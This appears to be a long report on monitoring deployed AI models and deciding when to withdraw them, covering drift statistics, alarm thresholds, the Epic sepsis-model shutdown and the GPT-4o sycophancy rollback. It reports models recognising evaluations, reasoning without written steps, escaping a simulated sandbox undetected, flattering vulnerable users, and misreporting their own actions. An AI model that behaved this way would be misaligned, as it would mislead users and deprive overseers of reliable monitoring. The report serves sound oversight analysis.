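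In the digit experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas set the tolerance at ten percentage points, fed in images 50 at a time, and ran the procedure 50 times for each kind of image. Clean digits showed no decline. In a simulation of gradual drift, they raised the share of one class from 25% to 85%, adding ten points after every 200 cases. The test consistently detected the harm. Larger increases in error are quicker to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows for a related method that the expected delay depends inversely on the size of the increase.

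The experiments use tolerances of five or ten percentage points. The retailer's entire limit is one failure in 10,000 sessions, 500 times smaller than the five-point tolerance, so the retailer would need far more data.

A second difficulty is that, for drifting data, the test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so it takes a while to reveal a new fault after a long good record. Suppose the assistant pays one unauthorised refund a day for 100 days and then three a day. Even if the retailer knew the true rates exactly, the average would take 34 days to pass 1.5 a day. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy in which a new test starts at every point in time and the alarm is raised as soon as any test fires. But with new tests always starting, a false alarm will probably come eventually, so the useful question is how long it takes.

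### A cumulative-sum chart for the refund assistant

The average run length is the average time until a false alarm, and the average detection delay is the average time from a real change to the alarm. If an organisation starts one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's tests every day with δ = 0.01, the average run length is at least 1/δ, or 100 days.

The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart is an older and simpler tool, from industrial quality control in the 1950s. Suppose the retailer can tolerate one unauthorised refund a day but not three. Each day it updates a running score S:

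S = the larger of 0 and (previous S + today's count − 1.82)

The alarm goes off when S exceeds 5. The 1.82 is (3 − 1)/ln 3, the daily count that would be equally likely at a rate of one a day and a rate of three. Counts above it favour the higher rate. If errors are independent, each unit of S makes the recent counts three times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so a score of 5 means they are 3⁵, or 243, times as likely.

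| Day | Unauthorised refunds | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.36 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.54 |
| 4 | 3 | 4.72 |
| 5 | 4 | 6.90 (alarm) |

No single day reached five refunds, but together the five days leave little doubt. Because S cannot fall below zero, a quiet month cannot offset a bad week that follows it.

The chart does much better than a limit on single days:

| Rule | Average run length at one refund a day | Average delay at three a day |
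|---|---|---|
| Five or more in one day | 270 days | 5 days |
| Six or more in one day | 1,700 days | 12 days |
| CUSUM above 5 | 1,500 days | 5 days |

A chart with an average run length of 1,500 days, or about four years, still has about a 22% chance of a false alarm in its first year. A provider that kept twenty such charts, one for each kind of request, would get a false alarm about every 75 days. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of each false alarm.

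The retailer also has to adjust the chart for traffic. On a day with 20,000 sessions instead of 10,000, a sound assistant will make about two errors, so the figure to subtract doubles to 3.64. The chart is tuned to detect a jump from one to three errors per 10,000 sessions, and it takes longer to detect a rise to two.

### The sepsis model that a hospital switched off

In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a model that warned staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software company Epic Systems had developed the model, and many hospitals used it. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the shutdown to spurious alerts. The chair of the committee that made the decision co-wrote the paper. The coronavirus pandemic had changed the hospital's patients and the relation between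 fever and bacterial sepsis. In the terms used above, both the inputs and their relation to the correct answers had drifted.

The hospital acted on reports from nurses, three to four weeks after it admitted its first Covid-19 patient. Wong, Cao and colleagues later compared alerts in the third week before each health system's first Covid-19 case with alerts in the third week after it (*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, 2021). The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Although the number of patients fell by 35%, alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day.

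Those figures give a PSI of about 0.10 for the split between patients with and without an alert. Two weeks later, when the share had reached 23%, the PSI was about 0.14. Under the banks' thresholds, this would have led only to an investigation. The nurses noticed the problem because they had to answer every alert.

It is less clear that the model had become inaccurate. Wong and colleagues did not measure its accuracy, and they point out that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. More of them may have needed attention. But even correct alerts can disrupt care when staff are overstretched. A hospital could therefore set a limit on alerts per nurse, which it can count the same day without knowing who had sepsis.

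Slower drift is harder for staff to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* took a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested it on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 of the later patients, 11 of whom would have sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it did with patients from 2008 to 2010. A nurse who sees a few patients per shift could easily overlook that change, but a cumulative chart would probably show it.

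Finlayson and colleagues list many other causes of drift in hospitals. A model for hip fractures relied on which scanner took the image. Routine updates to record-keeping software can change what a variable means. Higher payments for treating sepsis have led hospitals to record the diagnosis more often. This also affects methods that track errors, because the records they use as correct answers have changed. Finlayson and colleagues advise combining statistical monitoring with an easy way for clinicians to report problems, and running a model silently in a new setting before anyone acts on its output.

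### Repeated test prompts, and models that suspect a test

The provider of a language model can send the same test prompts to the live service every day. Because the prompts stay fixed, a lasting change in the results suggests that the model, its settings or the software around it has changed. The set of prompts has to be large. Suppose the model passes 95% of them. With 100 prompts, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so a real drop of 3 points, similar to the one Anthropic eventually found in its coding assistant, would be hard to distinguish from chance variation. With 2,000 prompts, the standard deviation is about 0.7 points, and the same drop would be easy to detect.

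Test prompts are also of little use for detecting very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions would appear about once every five days in a set of 2,000 ordinary prompts run daily.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that recent models often suspect they are being tested. This makes test results a weaker baseline for behaviour in real use. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test. Considering the possibility does not necessarily change what a model does, but cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own audit linked such awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The essay criticises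 the company for publishing little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour.

A model's ability to recognise tests makes drift harder to detect, especially if that ability changes between versions. If a model behaves somewhat better in tests than in real use, but by the same amount every day, a fall in its score is still evidence of drift. But if an update makes the model better at recognising tests, its score may rise while its behaviour with customers stays the same or gets worse. Replaying real past sessions as test prompts probably helps, since they look like ordinary use, but a provider cannot be sure that the model won't recognise them as tests.

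### Grading by another model

Live sessions avoid that problem, but providers often rely on a second model to grade them, and its mistakes can hide a rise in real breaches. Suppose the refund assistant handles 10,000 sessions a day and makes an unauthorised refund in one of them on average. The grader catches 90% of these breaches but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the sound sessions. It will flag about 11 sessions a day, and usually at most one will be a real breach. If the true breach rate triples, the average number of daily flags rises only from 10.9 to 12.7, which is well within normal daily variation.

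A clerk can separate real breaches from false alarms by checking all 11 flagged sessions. Breaches that the grader misses are harder to find. At these rates, it misses one breach in every 100,000 sessions, so a clerk who read unflagged sessions at random would have to read about that many to find one. It takes less work to plant known breaches among the sessions and count how many the grader catches, though real breaches may be harder to spot than planted ones.

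AISI took a similar approach to an automated monitor used to detect models cheating in evaluations. Its researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, then estimated how many cases it missed using examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. They treat the resulting counts as lower bounds.

For more common failures, staff can correct the grader's estimate by reviewing a small sample of sessions. Suppose the grader rates 4.0% of all sessions as unhelpful. Staff then read 500 sessions chosen at random and rate 5.0% of them as unhelpful, while the grader rated 3.8% of the same sessions that way. Adding the 1.2-point difference to the original 4.0% gives a corrected estimate of 5.2%. If the grader usually agrees with people, this estimate is more precise than one from the 500 sessions alone. Statisticians call the general approach prediction-powered inference,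 and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies it to the problem that Podkopaev and Ramdas studied.

The grader can also drift if its provider updates it, and the measured failure rate may then jump even though the assistant has not changed. An organisation should therefore pin the grader's version and test the grader again before changing versions. A grader built on the same underlying model as the assistant may also miss the same failures.

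### Privacy, delay and missing answers

Privacy rules may limit how many real sessions staff can read. If the retailer's staff can read only 1% of sessions, chosen at random, they will see an unauthorised refund about once every 100 days at the permitted rate and once every 33 days at triple that rate. A cumulative chart based on so few sessions would be nearly useless. The retailer could instead have software check every refund against the order record and report only daily totals, so that staff read a conversation only when the check fails.

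That works because a refund leaves a record. The provider of a general chat model has fewer such checks, and some business customers' contracts forbid it to store their conversations, so the conversations it is allowed to read are not a random sample. A fault that mainly affects hospitals, for example, could go undetected if hospitals are the customers most likely to insist on such contracts.

Delay in discovering errors adds to the harm. The cumulative chart takes about five days to detect three unauthorised refunds a day. If the retailer learned of each refund only when its accountants reconciled the books a month later, the alarm would come after about 35 days and 105 refunds.

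An organisation never learns whether some of a model's decisions were right. If the assistant wrongly refuses a refund and the customer gives up, nobody records an error, so the chart shows wrong payments but not these wrong refusals. A bank likewise never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. A person who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot may not find out, or may not tell the provider if they do.

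Users' ratings are an imperfect substitute, because people can like an answer that is bad for them, as OpenAI learned from an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025. To find wrong refusals, the retailer could have clerks decide a random sample of the refused claims again. This takes some staff time, but it produces correct answers that the retailer would not otherwise have.

### Monitoring agents that can evade the monitor

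The statistical methods above assume that a model doesn't try to avoid detection. That assumption is becoming less safe for AI agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks. Developers commonly have another model review an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many such techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening in pre-release tests, some faster than expected.

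One of those properties is that models have had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. For the models AISI had tested earlier, the figure was at most 6 minutes. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning has less evidence to use if the agent can solve such hard problems without writing its reasoning down.

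AISI also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off and told it to attempt the escape, so the result measures ability and is weak evidence of how often the model would try in ordinary use. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

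AISI concludes that monitoring is still useful, especially where misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. This is dangerous for an organisation that relies on triggers, because a weaker monitor makes the figures look better. If a monitor catches 90% of breaches before an update and 40% after it, the true number of breaches can double while the number recorded falls. The organisation therefore needs to remeasure the monitor's catch rate after every update, using planted breaches that resemble what the new version could do.

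## What does a false trigger cost, and where should the threshold lie?

A monitor's alarm is a reason to suspect a breach but seldom proves one, so the organisation has to decide whether to withdraw a model that may still be sound. The right choice depends on how likely the breach is and on the consequences of withdrawing a sound model or leaving a faulty one in use.

### The decision rule

Let F be the cost of withdrawing a sound model, M the cost of leaving a faulty one in service, and p the probability that the model has really breached its envelope. On average, withdrawing the model costs (1 − p)F and leaving it in service costs pM. Withdrawal is the cheaper choice when pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

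p > F / (F + M)

If M is 20 times F, the organisation should withdraw the model once the probability of a breach exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. If M is only three times F, it should wait until the probability exceeds 25%.

The rule often favours withdrawing a model that is probably sound. Similarly, a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate (Elkan, 2001, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*). *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) states the formula in the form used here, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give an equivalent one for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. The ratio of the two costs also determines how many errors of one kind are worth accepting to avoid one of the other. In an example from *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), a doctor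 who considers an untreated cancer four times as bad as needless chemotherapy would accept four needless treatments to avoid one untreated cancer, and should treat when the probability of cancer reaches 20%.

F and M must be measured from the same baseline. Elkan criticises a well-known German credit dataset for assigning a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank keeps the same money in both cases. The retailer would make this mistake if it counted the clerks' wages when it suspended a sound refund assistant but not when it suspended a faulty one. M should be the loss from leaving the fault alone minus the cost of the suspension that would have stopped it. If the loss is three times the cost of a suspension, M is only twice F and the threshold is 33% instead of 25%. If the loss is 20 times the cost, the correction only raises the threshold from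 4.8% to 5%.

*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives a medical example with a loss for each outcome: 95 for a missed disease, 15 for a treated disease, 5 for a needless intervention and 0 for correctly doing nothing. F is 5 and M is 95 − 15 = 80, so the threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or 5.9%.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn that doctors may count the chance of an event twice if they define a disease by the event that treatment is meant to prevent, such as a new blood clot. If one in ten of the retailer's breaches causes a serious loss of 200F and the rest cost nothing, the average loss per breach is 20F. M is then 20F if p is the probability of a breach, and 200F if p is the probability of the serious loss. Using 20F with the probability of the serious loss would count the one-in-ten chance twice.

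### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a real breach starts on 0.2% of days, and the monitor catches 90% of breaches on the day they start and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other days. Over 10,000 days, it will catch 18 of 20 breaches and raise about 100 false alarms. Only 18 of the 118 alarms, or about 15%, will be real.

If 15% of a monitor's alarms are correct, the retailer should suspend the assistant after every alarm when M = 20F, because 15% is well above the 5% threshold. When M = 3F, the retailer should wait. The two choices cost the same when M is about 5.5 times F.

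The 15% depends heavily on how common breaches are, which nobody knows precisely for a new model. If breaches start on 0.02% of days, only 1.8% of alarms are real, but if they start on 2% of days, 65% are. The retailer should therefore take an alarm more seriously just after an update, when a new fault is more likely, than after months without changes.

More monitors produce more false alarms. A monitor that raises a false alarm on 1% of days has an average run length of 100 days. If the retailer runs twenty independent monitors at that rate, at least one will raise a false alarm on about 18% of days, or 66 days a year. How often an alarm is real depends on what the extra monitors cover. If each covers a different kind of breach that starts on 0.2% of days, an alarm from any one of them is still real about 15% of the time. But if the twenty kinds of breach together start on only 0.2% of days,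 a day with at least one alarm has only a 1% chance of being the start of a real breach, and M would have to be about 99 times F to justify a suspension. To keep the combined false-alarm rate at 1% of days, the retailer would have to cut each monitor's rate to about 0.05%, which usually means catching fewer breaches.

### Waiting for a second day

The retailer could require alarms on two consecutive days before it suspends the assistant. Assume that a breach continues once it starts and that the monitor's errors on different days are independent.

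| Evidence from one monitor | Probability of a real breach | Suspend if M is more than |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm on the first day | 0.02% | 4,900F |
| An alarm on the first day | 15% | 5.5F |
| An alarm, then a day without one | 1.8% | 55F |
| Alarms on both days | 94% | 0.06F |

If the retailer suspended the assistant after a single alarm, it would do so wrongly between three and four times a year. Requiring alarms on two consecutive days reduces that to about once in 27 years, but a faulty assistant then keeps working for at least another day. The single-alarm rule catches 90% of breaches on the first day and 99% by the end of the second. The two-alarm rule can't catch any until the second day, when it catches 81%, though it may catch others later if they continue.

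At M = 20F, waiting is worthwhile if the extra day of a real breach costs less than about 4F. Occasional mistaken $50 refunds might meet that condition. A disclosure of customers' card details probably would not, because much of the harm occurs on the first day.

The assumption that false alarms are independent from day to day is optimistic, because a sale or a public holiday can cause them for several days running. If half of all false alarms recur the next day, a second alarm raises the probability of a breach only to about 25%, compared with 94% in the table. Having a clerk read the disputed sessions provides better confirmation than a second alarm from the same monitor, because the clerk is less likely to make the same error.

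### What users lose

The most direct part of F is the interruption to users, which can be large even when a newer model is ready to replace the old one. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which it presented as its most advanced model, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Although the replacement was planned, users protested within hours, and within days the company restored GPT-4o as an option.

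*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August. About 13% described depending on the model for work or other practical tasks, and about 27% described an emotional attachment to it. One user, who ran a creative business, called losing the model without notice "a huge blow to business". Others wrote about the model as if it were a friend who had died.

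Only 31 posts described the change as forced or imposed, but 52% of them made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the rest. Lai suggests that the loss of choice helped turn private grievances into a collective protest. An emergency withdrawal usually gives users no choice and no notice, so it might provoke a similar reaction, but people may accept a sudden loss more readily if the provider can point to a real danger.

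In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) used a language model to sort 61,846 original posts made under the same hashtag up to March 2026. Wu concludes that a technically newer version does not necessarily replace the old one effectively for the people who used it. OpenAI later acknowledged that some users had needed more time to move their existing uses to GPT-5. It gave about two weeks' notice when it removed GPT-4o again in February 2026.

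These studies show the kinds of loss better than their size. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are not typical users. The number of complaints is also a poor measure of F if the fault makes people like the model. A researcher cited in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) raised this concern about emotionally attuned models. An organisation that withdrew a model for flattering people too much should expect complaints from the people the model had flattered, though their distress would still be a real harm.

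Users may also turn to something less safe, as Waymo's passengers might by going back to human drivers. A hospital without its usual software may have to improvise. Chat model users may move to a service with weaker safeguards, though Lai found relatively few posts about switching providers. Harm from the substitute counts toward F when the withdrawn model was sound. When the model was faulty, that harm reduces M, because withdrawal then prevents less harm overall. If it cancels half of the benefit, M falls from 20F to 10F and the threshold rises from 5% to 9%.

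### Alarm fatigue

False alarms also make people slower to respond to real ones. Hospitals call this alarm fatigue and have measured it more thoroughly than AI companies have.

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 77 intensive-care beds for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, and each bed averaged 187 audible ones a day. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. Of 168 true alarms for one dangerous rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. The paper also describes a patient who died in a leading American hospital after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on the unit recalled hearing. Federal investigators found that alarm fatigue had contributed to the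 death.

For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, researchers at a children's hospital filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours and timed their responses to potentially critical alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room. They compared these times with the number of alarms in the previous two hours that came from the same patient's equipment and needed no action.

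| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Modelled response time, intensive care | Modelled response time, general ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

On the ward, the slowdown came mainly from a minority of very late responses. The observed median response time was slightly lower in the group with the most alarms (8.3 minutes) than in the group with the fewest (9.8 minutes). But the slowest quarter of responses took more than 57 minutes in the group with the most alarms, and more than about 18 minutes in the group with the fewest. The study was too small to adjust for the nurses' workload or how ill the patients were, so fatigue may not explain the whole difference.

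In the same study, 12.9% of the intensive-care alarms about patients' conditions needed action, close to the 15% of alarms that are real in the retailer's example. But the retailer's single monitor raises only about four alarms a year, far fewer than in intensive care, so nobody will stop noticing them. Fatigue is more likely among the clerks who check 11 flagged sessions every day and usually find at most one real breach. Rare alarms may still lose credibility if most are false, since people in psychology experiments quickly learn to ignore an unreliable alarm or delay responding to it.

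Even a small loss of trust adds substantially to the cost of false alarms. At the rates in the example, the monitor catches about 0.66 real breaches a year. If false alarms lead managers to ignore one alarm in ten, they miss an extra 0.066 breaches a year. At M = 20F, this costs 1.3F a year, which adds more than a third to the cost of each false alarm.

Staff who are tired of alarms may also change the limits. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* reports that the ways hospital staff cope include disabling alarms, turning the sound down until nobody can hear it, and moving limits to hazardous levels. A manager whose assistant has been suspended three times over false alarms will have a good argument for raising the threshold, and will sometimes be right. The retailer can guard against a hasty change by requiring whoever proposes it to calculate how many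 past breaches the new threshold would have missed.

### When people react to the threshold

People who know where a threshold lies may change their behaviour as it approaches. China's stock exchanges introduced a circuit breaker, an automatic halt to trading, in January 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 share index moved by 5% in a day, and until the next day if it moved by 7%. The index fell 7% on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January, when the market closed after just 14 minutes of actual trading, according to Quartz's *It took only 14 trading minutes to break China's stock market today*. The regulator suspended the mechanism that evening, after four trading days.

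Investors who expected the market to close had a reason to sell before it did, and their selling pushed the index closer to the limit. Because the two limits were only two percentage points apart, the first halt was also a sign that the second might be near. The regulator said that the circuit breaker's "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect", though it was not the main reason for the slump, according to Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016). A six-month ban on selling by major shareholders was also about to expire, so prices might have fallen sharply anyway.

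The exchanges could have found part of the problem beforehand by testing the rule on past trading data. BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), from a research institute of the Bank of Finland, notes that the rule would have suspended trading 20 times in the previous summer alone. Such a test would not have shown how investors would behave once the rule was in force. An organisation can test a proposed trigger on its old logs in the same way.

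Most users of an AI model have no comparable effect, because their leaving early does not make the model less safe. Some people could still exploit a published trigger. A fraudster who had found a way to get unauthorised refunds would hurry to collect them before the eighth case in a block triggered a suspension, and somebody who wanted the assistant offline could cause eight on purpose. The retailer could keep the exact number confidential but show it to an auditor. Customers who need to arrange a fallback mostly need to know that a suspension is possible and how long it might last.

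### Cheaper first responses

The formula F/(F + M) assumes that the only choices are withdrawing the model and doing nothing, and a third option changes the answer. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for a doctor who can also order a test. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, test first between the two, and treat at once above the upper one.

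Suppose the retailer can have a clerk review an alarm for a tenth of F, and the review confirms 90% of real breaches and 1% of false alarms. If M is 20F and the assistant does negligible harm during the review, the retailer should review first whenever the probability of a breach is between about 0.6% and 30%, which includes a typical alarm at 15%. But if a real breach would do harm worth 5F before the clerk finished, the upper threshold falls to about 12%, so for a typical alarm the retailer should suspend the assistant first and review afterwards.

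Graded responses have a similar effect. Suppose that letting the assistant draft refunds while clerks decide whether to issue them costs a fifth as much as a full suspension and prevents 90% of the harm. For an alarm that is real 15% of the time, this restriction is the cheapest of the three choices (doing nothing, restriction and suspension) for any M between about 1.2 and 44 times F. The retailer no longer has to know whether M is 3F or 20F, which mattered greatly when suspension was the only response. The restriction works this well only if it contains the fault, which it would not do if clerks approved every draft without reading it.

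The first response should also be easy to reverse. The retailer might hold all payments for two hours while somebody checks the alarm. If the alarm is false, customers get their refunds slightly late, but nobody loses one. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o within days because it still had the model. A shorter outage also justifies a more sensitive trigger. If a tested procedure for returning the assistant to service cuts F to a twelfth while M stays the same, the threshold falls from about 5% to 0.4%.

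Different kinds of breach need different thresholds. If an unauthorised refund has an M of 3F and a disclosure of card details has an M of 200F, the retailer should wait for a 25% probability in the first case and act at 0.5% in the second. Hospital staff seem to make a similar distinction. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) studied 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals over two months. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds and less severe clinical alarms after 132 seconds. It took 128 extra alarms an hour to delay the response to a severe alarm by one second, but only about five to delay the response to a less severe one by the same amount. Part of the gap may arise because staff have to silence the most severe alarms by hand. The distinction would lose its value if managers labelled every alarm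 severe.

### If nobody can estimate the cost of a catastrophe

Critics of this calculation can object that nobody knows what a catastrophe would cost. A provider can estimate lost subscriptions, but any figure for an engineered epidemic or the collapse of a power grid would be little better than a guess, and some people object to putting any price on deaths.

One reply is that the decision requires only the ratio between the costs, because Elkan shows that multiplying every cost by the same positive number leaves the best decision unchanged. Any threshold for withdrawal also implies a ratio, even if the organisation never writes one down. A team that withdraws a model only when a breach is more likely than not is acting as if M were equal to F, and few people would defend that ratio for a catastrophe.

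The organisation can also test a range of ratios. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the same rule to an AI system that helps allocate donated kidneys. It reports results for seven cost ratios, fixed in advance, that range from 0.1 to 9 and give thresholds from 91% down to 10%. In the retailer's case, a single alarm justifies suspension for any M above 5.5F, so managers can agree to suspend after one alarm even if they cannot say whether M is 50F or 5,000F.

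These replies are less convincing when M is extremely large. If M were a million times F, the threshold would be about one in a million. In the example, the probability of a breach is 200 times higher than that even on a day without an alarm, so the model could never stay in service. No practical monitor could make such a model acceptable, and the provider would need to deal with the risk before release, for example by removing the capability that makes the catastrophe possible. F can also be very large, since withdrawing a model that a hospital depends on might cause deaths too. It would be a mistake to consider the worst outcome on only one side.

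The people who choose the ratio may not bear both losses in full. Suppose M is 20F for society as a whole, but the provider would bear only a tenth of the harm from a breach and all of the loss from a withdrawal. For the provider, M is then 2F, so it would wait until the probability of a breach exceeded 33%. After an alarm that is real 15% of the time, it would keep the model running even though society would be better off if it stopped. Liability for the harm, or a threshold set by someone outside the company, might remove this conflict, but better estimates of the harm would not.

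## What have AI laboratories done when a deployed model misbehaved?

Since 2024, AI laboratories have had to decide several times whether to keep a misbehaving model in service. In the best-documented case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025 and withdrew the update within days. It had made the model sycophantic, meaning the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

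### The GPT-4o rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. For the next two days staff watched usage, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday they had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported on Tuesday that free users already had the old version back and that paying users would get it later that day.

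Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some replies that users reported. When one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in 100,000 of them received similar encouragement in a week, that would be 5,000 people.

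The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people tend to press thumbs-up for answers that agree with them. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

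### Why the update passed its tests

OpenAI put the combined model through four kinds of check before release.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff's impressions from using the model | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
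| A/B test (new and old versions compared on live users) | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of these measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made this research part of its release process. The A/B test was especially weak evidence, whatever its size, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped to cause the fault by rewarding flattery.

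The company chose the favourable numbers over the testers' unease and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's article of the same name, considers this the biggest mistake of the episode. A written rule might have helped, like the retailer's rule that two of three reviewers can suspend the refund assistant. If objections from two testers had automatically delayed a release by a week, the company would not have had to weigh a vague impression against an A/B test. The value of such a rule depends on how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be sound, which OpenAI has not published.

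OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the company had attached no measurement, threshold or response to that guidance. A simple limit would not have been hard to write. Suppose OpenAI had kept 2,000 prompts in which a user describes a bad plan, and the previous version endorsed 5% of the plans. A rule that blocked any version scoring above 8% would almost never block one as good as the old version, and would have a more than 99% chance of blocking one with an underlying rate of 10%. Agreeing on which plans are bad and grading the answers would be harder. Sycophancy that builds up over a long conversation would need a different test.

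### What came of the promises

OpenAI promised six changes. It would treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even if the evidence rested on judgement and the A/B test results were good. It would give hands-on testing more weight, improve its offline and A/B tests, and test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec. In some cases it would let volunteers try a version before release. It would also announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

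Three months later, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes, had arranged no independent check of them, and had not disclosed the benchmarks it used to decide on releases. There has since been some evidence of change. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 includes a sycophancy test on which the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). In January 2026, OpenAI announced a system prompt change that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, the kind of small update it had not announced in April 2025. The notice describes the intended improvement but lists no known limitations.

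The promise about blocking releases has the best support. In May 2025 OpenAI said it used its tests for deception and hallucination more to track progress than to stop a launch. In September 2026 the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

All six promises concern what OpenAI does before a release or how it announces one. None specifies what would make OpenAI roll back the next faulty update, or how soon. In April 2025, staff monitored the update for two days before deciding to roll it back, and OpenAI has not committed to deciding faster.

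### How a rollback works

A rollback requires a complete copy of the earlier system, including its weights, prompts, filters and settings. Storing a copy is cheap, but the provider also needs servers to run it. Suppose a provider keeps the old version loaded on 5% of its servers. To move all traffic back, it must load that version onto the other 95%, in batches small enough to keep the service running. If each batch is a tenth of the servers and takes two hours, the rollback takes about 20 hours. OpenAI attributes the 24 hours its rollback took to managing stability and avoiding new problems.

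A staged release makes the decision easier, because the old version still serves most users and staff can compare the two versions on the same days and the same kinds of request. They should keep each user on one version, because switching in the middle of a task makes the comparison less reliable. Another method, the shadow test, sends copies of real requests to the new version but shows users only the old version's answers. It uses extra computing power and cannot show how people react to the new answers. If the model is an agent, engineers must also block the new version's actions so that it doesn't, for example, issue real refunds.

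A staged release reveals common faults sooner than rare ones. Suppose the retailer gives 10% of its 10,000 daily sessions to a new version of the refund assistant. If unhelpful answers rise from 4% to 6%, staff need about 1,500 graded sessions on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The new version handles that many sessions in a day and a half. An increase in unauthorised refunds from one to five in 10,000 sessions is much harder to detect, because the new version would make only one such refund every two days, or one every 20 days if it received 1% of sessions.

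Releasing a new version to a small share of traffic first still limits the damage from a fault that takes a long time to discover. If the version issues five wrong refunds per 10,000 sessions and accountants need 30 days to find them, it will have issued 150 by then at full traffic of 10,000 sessions a day, but only 15 at a tenth of that traffic.

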